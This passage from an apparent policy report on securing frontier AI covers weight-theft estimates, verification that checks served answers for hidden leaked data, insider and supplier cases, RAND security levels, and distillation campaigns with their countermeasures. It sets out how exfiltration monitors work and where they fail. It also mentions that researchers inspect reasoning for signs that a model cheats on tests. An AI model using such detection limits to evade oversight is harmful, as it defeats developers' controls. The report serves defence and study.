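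The estimate also depends heavily on how well the developer watches its servers. The study assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the thief each day. In the text-only case, this gives the thief a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed without compression and an 83 per cent chance with it. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent, the thief's chance with compression would fall to 15 per cent. The study also assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that moving more data does not make a thief easier to spot, which probably understates the risk of being caught in the faster thefts.

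Brown and colleagues examined three defences built into the weights. One was to train a model so that its weights had fewer patterns to compress, which made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder. Another, proposed earlier, was to rearrange the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can partly undo the rearrangement mathematically. The researchers easily recovered one layer, but recovering the full model was much harder.

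The most promising defence was a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training. The mark can show which data centre a leaked copy came from, but it can't prevent a theft. The researchers did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. Heavy compression discards fine detail, so it might also damage the mark.

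### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer that cannot limit traffic tightly can instead check whether the answers it sends out are ones the model would have given. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software chooses among them using a random number from a generator with a known starting value, called a seed. If a developer runs the same model again with the same prompt and seed, the answer should be nearly the same. Rounding differences leave more than one plausible token at only about 2 per cent of positions. An intruder who alters an answer to hide data in it will usually produce tokens that the second run would not.

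The developer's gateway records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server runs the model on a random sample of these records and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to have produced from that prompt and seed. The security team investigates if too many tokens are flagged. Checking takes less compute than generating the answers again, because the server already has each complete answer and can check all its tokens in a single pass.

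The method also limits how much a thief can hide without triggering an alarm. If *k* different tokens would pass the check at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. For example, if 2 per cent of positions allow two tokens (one bit each) and the rest allow only one (zero bits), the thief can hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 17 if they could choose freely from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens.

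Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they found that a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's capacity. For a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day, the check would increase the time needed to leak a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. This calculation assumes that the weights can't be compressed, and tenfold compression would reduce the 200 days to 20.

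The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper gives it once as 0.01 and once as 0.01 per cent, a hundredfold difference. If the rate refers to single tokens, a 500-token answer would trigger five false alarms at the higher rate, while at the lower rate only about one such answer in 20 would trigger any. A security team might be able to keep up with the alarms at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

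The method works only if the verification server and the logs are free of intruders, nobody can predict which answers the server will check, and the thief has no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of answers. It covers only text. The researchers leave open whether specially chosen prompts could create many more positions with several acceptable tokens. Different people should run the serving system and the verification server, because an insider who controls both could switch off the alarm.

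### Tests by outside attackers

Developers can find out whether the controls work together only by having someone attack them. SL1 includes an internal review once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside company must test the system before the developer treats it as secure, and the developer also pays outsiders who report flaws. For SL3, RAND wants a well-funded, elite external team with access to the system's design and code. The team should try to reach the weights, test the physical security, and act as a dishonest employee.

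These tests expose gaps between the written rules and what people do, such as a door that staff prop open. They are expensive, take up engineers' time, and give another group of outsiders detailed knowledge of the defences. They often fail because the developer restricts what the testers may try. If the testers may not touch the customer service system or trick employees, they will miss the likely routes of attack. The developer also has to fix the flaws they find and test again, because attackers would want to steal a list of known flaws.

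### Employees who take secrets with them

The best-known insider cases in AI involve know-how rather than weights. Know-how is harder to contain, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods can be passed on just by letting someone see a screen.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. According to US prosecutors, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was there.

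Google noticed a later upload by Ding in December 2023. Prosecutors say that he then signed a statement that he had deleted those files, but didn't mention the ones he had uploaded earlier. Google found the earlier files only when it searched his past activity, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

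Google had granted Ding access to confidential material for his job, so a need-to-know rule, which limits people to what their work requires, would not have stopped him by itself. Vetting at hiring would not have stopped him either, because his contacts with the start-up began about three years later. Developers have to ask about outside jobs and investments regularly. After the first suspicious upload, they should also search everything the person has moved instead of relying on a signed promise from someone who may be lying.

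xAI's suit against a former engineer concerns the weeks around a departure. In August 2025 the company accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI as well, but in February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint, with permission to amend it, because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. The claims against the engineer are allegations, and a court order can restrain a person but cannot find every copy of a file.

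Offboarding therefore has to start before someone's last day. When an employee resigns, the company should limit their access to what their remaining work requires and review their recent downloads, going back months if possible. On the last day, it should close all their accounts, including those with outside suppliers, and collect their devices. People who change teams need a similar check. Under SL2, security teams should already remove permissions that staff no longer need, but this is easy to forget when nobody is leaving.

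Outsiders can also steal know-how without recruiting anyone. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data. RAND's SL2 would have required OpenAI to report the breach to law enforcement if it counted as severe.

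Storing the weights separately seems to have helped somewhat in that case, but it did not protect what people wrote about their work. Smaller discussion groups and automatic deletion of old messages would reduce what one intruder can read. They also make it harder for researchers to learn from each other, which is a large part of why companies have such forums.

### Suppliers

Suppliers need the same attention, because their staff can have an insider's access without working for the developer. RAND cites the breach of the US retailer Target, in which the attackers first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor. Outsiders also gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor.

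At SL2, the security team reviews every new supplier. SL3 requires suppliers to match the developer's security and calls for an inventory of all the software the developer uses. These rules exclude careless suppliers, but also some good small ones that cannot manage the paperwork. They fail when the review covers only direct suppliers. The intruders at Fireworks AI, for example, entered through an outside cloud provider, which a Fireworks customer might never have thought to check. A contract should therefore specify where copies of the weights may go, how quickly the supplier must report a break-in, and when its access ends.

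### What these controls cost the staff

Access limits and monitoring affect many honest people to catch a few dishonest ones. Researchers who feel distrusted may leave, or move their discussions to private phones, where the company has no protection. Monitoring is easier to accept if it covers the weights and other listed secrets rather than everything an employee types, and if the company explains what it records. Searching an employee's logs should require a reason and a second person's approval, so that a manager can't use them in a personal dispute.

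Nationality is a poor way to identify dishonest staff, though cases like Ding's can tempt a company to avoid hiring people from China or other rival states. Hiring them does carry a real risk, because a government can pressure an employee by threatening relatives at home. But screening by nationality misses the disgruntled local engineer and the employee who leaves for a nearby competitor. AI companies also depend heavily on researchers born abroad, and those they reject may take their skills to a competitor or back to a rival state.

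Suspicion can also make security worse, because employees who are threatened are more likely to report it if doing so won't end their careers. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it fostered a perception of bias against people of Chinese origin. At SL3, applying the same access rules to everyone and giving practical help to staff who come under pressure seems better than exclusion.

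Secrecy rules can also silence people who see their company doing something dangerous. An employee who copies documents to show a regulator that a safety test failed may look the same in the logs as a thief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, warned its board in a memo after the 2023 intrusion that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign theft. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied.

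Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right in such a dispute, so a developer should set the rules beforehand. Its confidentiality agreements can state that staff may take safety concerns to regulators, and someone outside the security team can handle internal reports. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee with a serious concern can then report it without copying the company's secrets to a private account.

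## Protecting model weights against states

SL3 relies on a well-run company being able to keep its software up to date, trust the machines it buys and keep strangers out of its buildings. A company can't count on any of these against a capable state. RAND designed SL4 and SL5 for such attackers, and both are far more expensive and inconvenient than the lower levels.

### What a capable state can do

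A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, so no update fixes it. The best-resourced states have many of them. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic. Over nine years, people reported 21 high-severity flaws in it, and skilled attackers often know of such flaws years before anyone reports them. Developers therefore have to assume that a state can break into some of their software even when it is fully updated.

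Security teams often judge a defence by what it would cost to break, for example $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser. RAND warns that this measure is misleading for states, which have often already paid for the flaw and can use it against many targets, so the next attack costs them much less.

States can also tamper with hardware before the developer receives it. A chip altered in the factory may contain a backdoor that bypasses every later defence. Agents can enter a building, or pick up the faint electrical and radio signals that computers give off, which may reveal data even if the computer has no network connection. States can bribe or threaten an employee, get their own agent hired, or gain influence over the company through an investor.

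The scale of these efforts is hard to measure. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. The director was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that sets the FBI's budget, so he may have had an incentive to emphasize the threat. The number of hackers is also weak evidence of how many could break into a well-guarded server.

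RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about attacks that use physical entry, suppliers, recruited staff or access to isolated networks, and especially about those that use stray signals or large stocks of zero-days. Few attackers use these methods and few academics study them, so there is little public evidence on them.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

At SL4, the developer stops relying on software and general-purpose machines for its most important protections. For example, an intruder who controls a program that caps the rate of outgoing data can raise the cap. If hardware enforces the cap, the intruder would have to physically change the equipment to send data any faster.

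| Area | SL4 adds | SL5 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored weights | Isolated storage; a hardware limit on outgoing data | A completely separate network; no spare way to recover encryption keys |
| Running models | Confidential computing; specialised hardware for all outside connections | Answers that always take the same time, so that timing reveals nothing |
| Buildings | More guards; no personal devices near the machines | Supervision of everyone inside; routine device inspections; measures to mask stray signals |
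| People | Occasional integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Code audits for hardware; a strict list of permitted software | Software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers |
| Testing | Repeated attempts to steal the weights; testers who know how intelligence agencies work | An active search for unknown flaws |

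Some of these measures can hurt the developer. If there is no backup way to recover keys, an intruder can't reach them through an emergency account, but a developer that loses its keys also loses whatever they protected. SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping a service running. If a critical fault appears on the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even if customers have to wait.

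Weights are hardest to protect from states when the model serves customers. Under RAND's SL5, weights stay on a network with no outside connection "except for production use". A copy that serves customers contains the same weights as the isolated copy, so full isolation helps most with models that the developer has not yet released. RAND says that developers need more research before they can run commercial models at SL5.

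### Hardware that runs a model but never reveals its weights

RAND proposes protecting weights with a device modeled on the hardware security modules that banks and other businesses use. These modules are sealed devices that hold a secret key and use it on request, for example to sign a payment, but have no command that outputs the key. The AI version would take in a prompt and return an answer while the weights stayed inside.

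The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes most of the parts that such a device would need. The manufacturer builds an identity key into each AI chip. The chip uses this key to prove to a remote party that it is genuine and runs approved software, and the remote party sends it sensitive data only after receiving that proof. The chip decrypts the data internally, and the surrounding computer cannot read the chip's protected memory, even if an intruder fully controls that computer. Data stays encrypted as it travels between chips. If someone opens the chip, it may erase what it holds.

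The Standard requires physical tamper protection wherever unencrypted data exists, including in the parts that do the calculations. This goes further than the confidential computing that developers can already buy, which leaves weights unencrypted in the GPU's working memory.

Approved functions can still leak the weights, because a series of small operations, each harmless alone, might together copy them out. One suggested remedy is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order. Another is to combine operations into larger blocks that someone has checked as a whole. Both are hard to work with for researchers who want to try a new operation every day, and the Standard leaves open whether these methods can work for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings.

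A hardware security module guards a short key, which is much easier than guarding a frontier model's weights, because the weights take up terabytes across many chips. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance among the field's tasks, and confidential computing fourth. Both rankings suggest that experts still saw a lot of work to do in 2026.

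### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the Standard, is a project of a US non-profit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it brings together about 50 people from AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and national security. It aims to give US developers the option of activating SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

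Version 0.1 of the Standard contains 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures. Eleven of the controls concern computer systems and communications, and nine suppliers. The 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would need. The Task Force started with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. A company can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre, and chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to be manufactured. The Task Force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029 and says the work has to start now.

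#### Networks

Everything that handles protected information sits on a separate network with no outside connections. The weights are held in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks within it where only tested and signed code may run. Researchers can try out unreviewed code on the wider network, where errors or hidden malicious code cannot expose the weights directly.

Physically limiting the speed of the outgoing connection makes stealing the weights take too long to be useful, even if nobody notices the theft. To stay within the limit, a developer can leave out a model's intermediate reasoning and send only its answer. It can also let the strongest model plan an experiment and have a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. The Standard sets no figure for it.

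Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. These requirements conflict with the growing practice of training one model across several data centres, and the Task Force lists this conflict as a major open question.

Incoming data is also dangerous, because a training file or prompt may contain hidden instructions. The Standard therefore calls for all outside data to be held in a separate area until software has screened it, and for people to review suspicious cases. It acknowledges that no current screening method can reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

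#### Buildings and staff

The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are banned unless safety rules require them, and all equipment uses cables instead of wireless connections. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Shielded cabinets inside the enclaves must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. The Task Force has not decided whether full shielding is necessary.

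Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company checks them again every 13 to 18 months, with those at the highest levels checked most often. Restrictions increase with the level. Employees at level 3 must report foreign contacts, those at level 4 must also report travel, and those at level 5 accept limits on what they can do after leaving.

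#### Suppliers

Security requirements have to cover direct suppliers, the companies that supply them, and companies further back where possible. The developer tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery, and inspects critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. Where two secure buildings exchange data, it uses encryption devices from two manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It can't use two manufacturers for everything, because some products may have only one suitable supplier.

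### Where developers need government help

Vetting is the clearest example of security work that a private company cannot fully do alone. It can interview an applicant's references and search records it can legally access, but it cannot check what an intelligence service knows about the person. The Standard suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers. US government contractors can also buy encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, and may get access to trusted chip factories.

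It is less clear who should approve the secure buildings. Version 0.1 lets the developer's own security officer certify them, and the Task Force asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. A developer under commercial pressure has a reason to be lenient when certifying its own buildings.

Nevo would give the US government a much larger role. Agencies would share technology for making hardware tamper-proof, including some they have kept secret. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test the security of important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using zero-days and physical break-ins that commercial testers cannot legally or practically match. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about planned thefts.

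Nevo's plan also includes secure data centres that the government would own and companies would help run, as they do some national laboratories. It would begin with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These could also house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives no breakdown, but part of the money would presumably buy computing capacity the country would want anyway.

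In the talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), one of the Task Force's two leaders suggested that the government could use cheaper incentives, offering lower electricity prices or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level. That would make security less of a burden on the companies that invest in it, though exemptions from building rules may harm the neighbours.

Government help also has drawbacks for the developer. An agency that vets the staff, guards the building and tests the defences learns how to get in. If the danger is that a government might misuse a powerful model, giving that government this role could increase the risk. The companies would also depend on one country's approval for their employees, many of whom are foreign.

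### Assessments since 2024

RAND judged in 2024 that, with off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice, nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It estimated that the necessary measures would take about five years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the same estimate and adds that the measures would need massive investment.

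Later assessments are not much more hopeful. In May 2025 Thiergart said US companies were not on track even to have the option of SL5, and the effort was probably about three years late. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, unless the current approach changes, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research.

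Developers now have a partial list of things to build. The Standard's 2028/2029 target is roughly five years after RAND's report, but it is a goal for having the option, and much depends on chips that may not be ready. Thiergart herself wanted the main infrastructure in place earlier, within one to two years, because she thought human-level AI might be less than two years away.

### Whether state-proof security is feasible

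People who want to start a national effort now mainly cite these long lead times. They argue that if a government waits to design the building until it discovers that a model is strategically dangerous, it will be too late. Nevo also argues that companies will invest too little on their own, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw to use in a future war, the company loses no profit in peacetime. He wants the government to develop the tools without necessarily requiring anyone to use them yet.

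Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had warned its board about foreign theft, argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that waiting to improve security is even riskier for methods than for weights. Developers are working out the key methods for much stronger systems years before they train them, so a spy can steal those methods now. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reported severe vulnerabilities in current frontier AI security after interviews with more than 100 specialists, including people who had run cyber operations for states.

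Some of RAND's experts held the opposite view, that no amount of preparation will protect a model in daily use. The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs, people have to maintain the machines, and the machines contain parts from many suppliers. An attacker with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion needs only one way in. Thiergart, who leads an effort to make SL5 possible, listed as an open question whether a developer could still run models for users under SL5.

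In practice, a company that finds full isolation too inconvenient may install something weaker and call it SL5, which would be easier if companies certified their own security.

But a defence can be useful even if it only delays a theft. If open-weight models catch up within a year or so, a state that needs two years to steal a model would gain little from it. Even partial measures would make each theft take more resources, and states can run only a few operations at this level. The argument that defence is impossible is strongest when a model stays valuable for many years, or when a state has penetrated the developer's systems before the new defences are in place.

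The third position is that strong security might work but would slow careful developers too much. Thiergart called US clearance procedures too slow for the industry, and said that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to remote data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights from states might also have to restrict communication between its staff. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that state-proof security would slow safety research "a lot", along with work on capabilities. A careful developer could then lose its lead and fall behind on making its models safe.

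Whether security is worth the slowdown it causes depends on the size of the slowdown, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose a careful developer is 12 months ahead of a careless competitor, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If security lowers the chance of theft in the next year from 30 to 10 per cent, it preserves an average of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months of the lead. A 10 per cent slowdown over the same year shortens the lead by 1.2 months, so the security is worth having. A 20 per cent slowdown cancels the benefit, and a larger one shortens the lead by more than the security preserves.

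These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the harms of theft besides a lost lead, such as misuse of the model, which make security more valuable. It also leaves out that a slowdown helps every competitor, including those that would never steal anything, which weakens the case for security.

Developers that all had to meet the same requirements would be at little competitive disadvantage to one another, although developers in other countries could still move ahead. The Task Force's plan to prepare SL5 and activate it later would also postpone most of the loss in speed. Developers would still have to spend money on buildings and chips up front, and the weights would be less protected during the three to six months of activation, when a state that learned of the decision would have a strong reason to steal them before it was complete.

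## Limiting copying through a model's outputs

Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities even if the developer prevents every government from stealing the weights. Checking answers for hidden data does not detect distillation, because each answer is exactly what the model was supposed to give.

### How distillation works

The copier starts with its own model, the student, which has already learned language and general facts from a large body of text. It collects prompts that require the skill it wants to copy, such as repairing software, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest token by token. Learning from worked solutions takes much less compute than learning by trial and error.

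The answers are more useful for training a student model if they include the teacher's reasoning steps. The student learns little about how to solve hard mathematics problems from the final answers alone, but it may learn a lot from the steps.

The teacher model can also grade answers that the student model writes, and training then reinforces the answers that score well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, warns that a model asked to explain its grading also reveals how it reasons.

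### What the copy gains and what it lacks

Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller has only samples of the model's behaviour. The student therefore learns most about the tasks in the prompts and may miss abilities that the prompts didn't require the teacher to use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, models distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges they were trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the finding is plausible because planning and finding errors are useful in almost every field. If the finding is right, refusing dangerous questions won't stop someone from distilling a dangerous ability by asking only harmless ones.

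A model trained on another model's outputs lacks the original's filters and account checks, as a model run from stolen weights does. The copy could learn to refuse harmful requests from the original's refusals, but a developer who wants useful answers has little reason to keep those refusals in the training data. The copy's safety therefore depends on the safeguards its developer adds.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

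In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies went through resellers that run large networks of such accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

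Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

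The periods differ, so the totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half.

The Alibaba figure of 151 million exchanges is much higher than the one Anthropic gave two US senators in a letter in June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million came after 5 June, or more than two million a day. Either the operators sped up after Anthropic complained to the senators or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed, and neither explanation is reassuring about the defences.

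In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six firms of running such campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

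Anthropic's September report names all of those six companies except StepFun, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may have relied heavily on information from US developers, so the advisory is not clearly independent confirmation. At least one detail is also muddled, because the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The original R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5's release that August, so it cannot have been trained on GPT-5's outputs, though the advisory may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

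China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless, described distillation as common practice, and said that US developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Alibaba had not responded in June either, when the state-run Global Times asked about Anthropic's letter.

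Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. This makes it likely that people linked to these developers used Anthropic's models heavily and disguised their use. Outsiders can't check the totals, because Anthropic holds the logs.

### Identity checks and usage limits

A developer can ask customers to prove who they are before they get access, or only once their behaviour looks suspicious. Anthropic does the latter for accounts that appear to resell Claude or to operate from countries it doesn't serve, and bans those that fail the check. The check is weak against a distiller using credentials stolen from a real company. It also doesn't stop a distiller from buying records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

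Honest customers have to hand over identity documents, which some can't obtain and others, such as dissidents who need anonymity, have good reason to withhold. Students, security researchers and start-ups may also face extra checks, because Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited the programmes meant for those groups.

Usage limits force a distiller to run more accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. With a limit of 150 exchanges a day per account, the same volume would have required about 20,000 accounts. That would cost more, but Anthropic had already seen one reseller manage more than 20,000 accounts at once. The International AI Safety Report also gives an example of useful fine-tuning on 1,000 answers, which suggests that a careful distiller may not need much volume.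 A limit of 150 a day would also cut off many programmers who leave Claude working on a large project.

### Detecting coordinated accounts

Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for help with data analysis are suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts, even if each request looks ordinary on its own. Developers look for accounts that share payment methods, send requests in synchronized patterns or concentrate on one valuable skill. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the CISA advisory, including nonstop use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits.

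Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network and remove all its accounts together.

If distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 990 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. A developer that bans every flagged account would mostly ban honest customers, so it needs a second check and a quick way for customers to appeal.

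Safety researchers are especially likely to be flagged. To test whether a model gives dangerous advice, they may use an automated program to send thousands of similar prompts about one narrow ability, day and night. Registering such projects in advance would help, but the developer would also learn what its critics plan to test.

Detection also requires the developer to keep and sometimes read what customers write. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. It says the requests involved live passwords, police databases and one company's plans for its AI programme. The investigation exposed these customers' work to Anthropic, though they had never chosen to deal with it.

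### Hiding or altering the reasoning

Developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning because it is the most useful part of an answer for anyone copying the model. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning and keeps the full version encrypted. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek still recovered some of it. Another developer, which Anthropic does not name in this case, tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would expose the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that had let researchers move reasoning traces between models.

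Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder for everyone to check. Xu, Robey and colleagues point out in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that models now solve problems and even make decisions for people who can't see how. A doctor or programmer reading the full reasoning might spot a bad assumption that a summary would leave out. Outside safety researchers also lose evidence, because they look in the reasoning for signs that a model is cheating on a test. The developer could show the reasoning to selected researchers under contract, but would then have to decide whom to trust.

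Another option is to leave the reasoning visible but make it less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this as the model writes, by shifting the probabilities towards tokens that make the text worse training data while trying to preserve the model's performance.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead has a program rewrite the reasoning afterwards. In the best case, this cut the accuracy of student models on reasoning tests by 61.3 per cent, while the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved. Stronger students were harmed more, apparently because they learned the corrupted patterns better. However, a real opponent would adapt. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese developers already check the answers they collect for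 countermeasures, and Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude itself to clean up captured reasoning.

Altered reasoning can mislead honest readers as well as student models. The agencies go further and recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, and they suggest moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A researcher secretly given a weaker model might publish wrong results about how safe or capable the real one is, whereas an honest customer who loses an account knows it and can complain. Developers should run an identity check on accounts that are merely suspicious, and make secret changes only when they are very sure the user is a distiller.

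### Marking the answers

A developer can also put a faint statistical mark in its model's answers, which another model picks up when trained on them. Suppose the developer's model slightly prefers one of two equally good wordings in many places. An unrelated model would choose that wording about half the time. If a suspect model chose it 600 times in 1,000 independent trials, the probability of a result that high by chance would be less than one in a billion.

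The trace-rewriting study detected its marks with few questions to the suspect model and almost no false alarms. *How to catch a distilled model*, a LessWrong post, describes another hidden signature that carries over to a student model. Marks have little effect on honest users as long as they don't make the answers worse.

A mark provides evidence only after the copying has happened, and it doesn't show how the student's developer got the text. People post a lot of AI writing online, so a model trained on public web pages might pick up a mark without its developer intending to copy anything. It is also unclear what the copied model's developer could do with proof. The LessWrong post says that no specific law prohibits distillation, although the leading developers' terms of service ban using their outputs to train competing models. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026)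 doubted that the US government's plan to counter distillation would worry Chinese developers.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Distillers can move to whichever company has the weakest defences. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model. If Anthropic had warned the other company in time, that company might have recognised the accounts or the prompts.

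Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic thinks that US antitrust rules make this harder and has asked Congress to help. But the companies could also use such exchanges to agree on whom to serve, which is the kind of collusion the rules are meant to prevent.

If AI companies share lists of banned customers, one company's mistake can lock an honest customer out of the others. A small research group that Anthropic wrongly banned could still go to OpenAI, unless OpenAI acted on the same list. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing technical signs of a copying campaign instead of customers' names, letting warnings expire, and making each recipient check the evidence before it bans anyone.

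### Whether the complaint is merely commercial

Critics argue that distillation is ordinary practice and that US companies object only because they are losing money. In Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". (Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too.)

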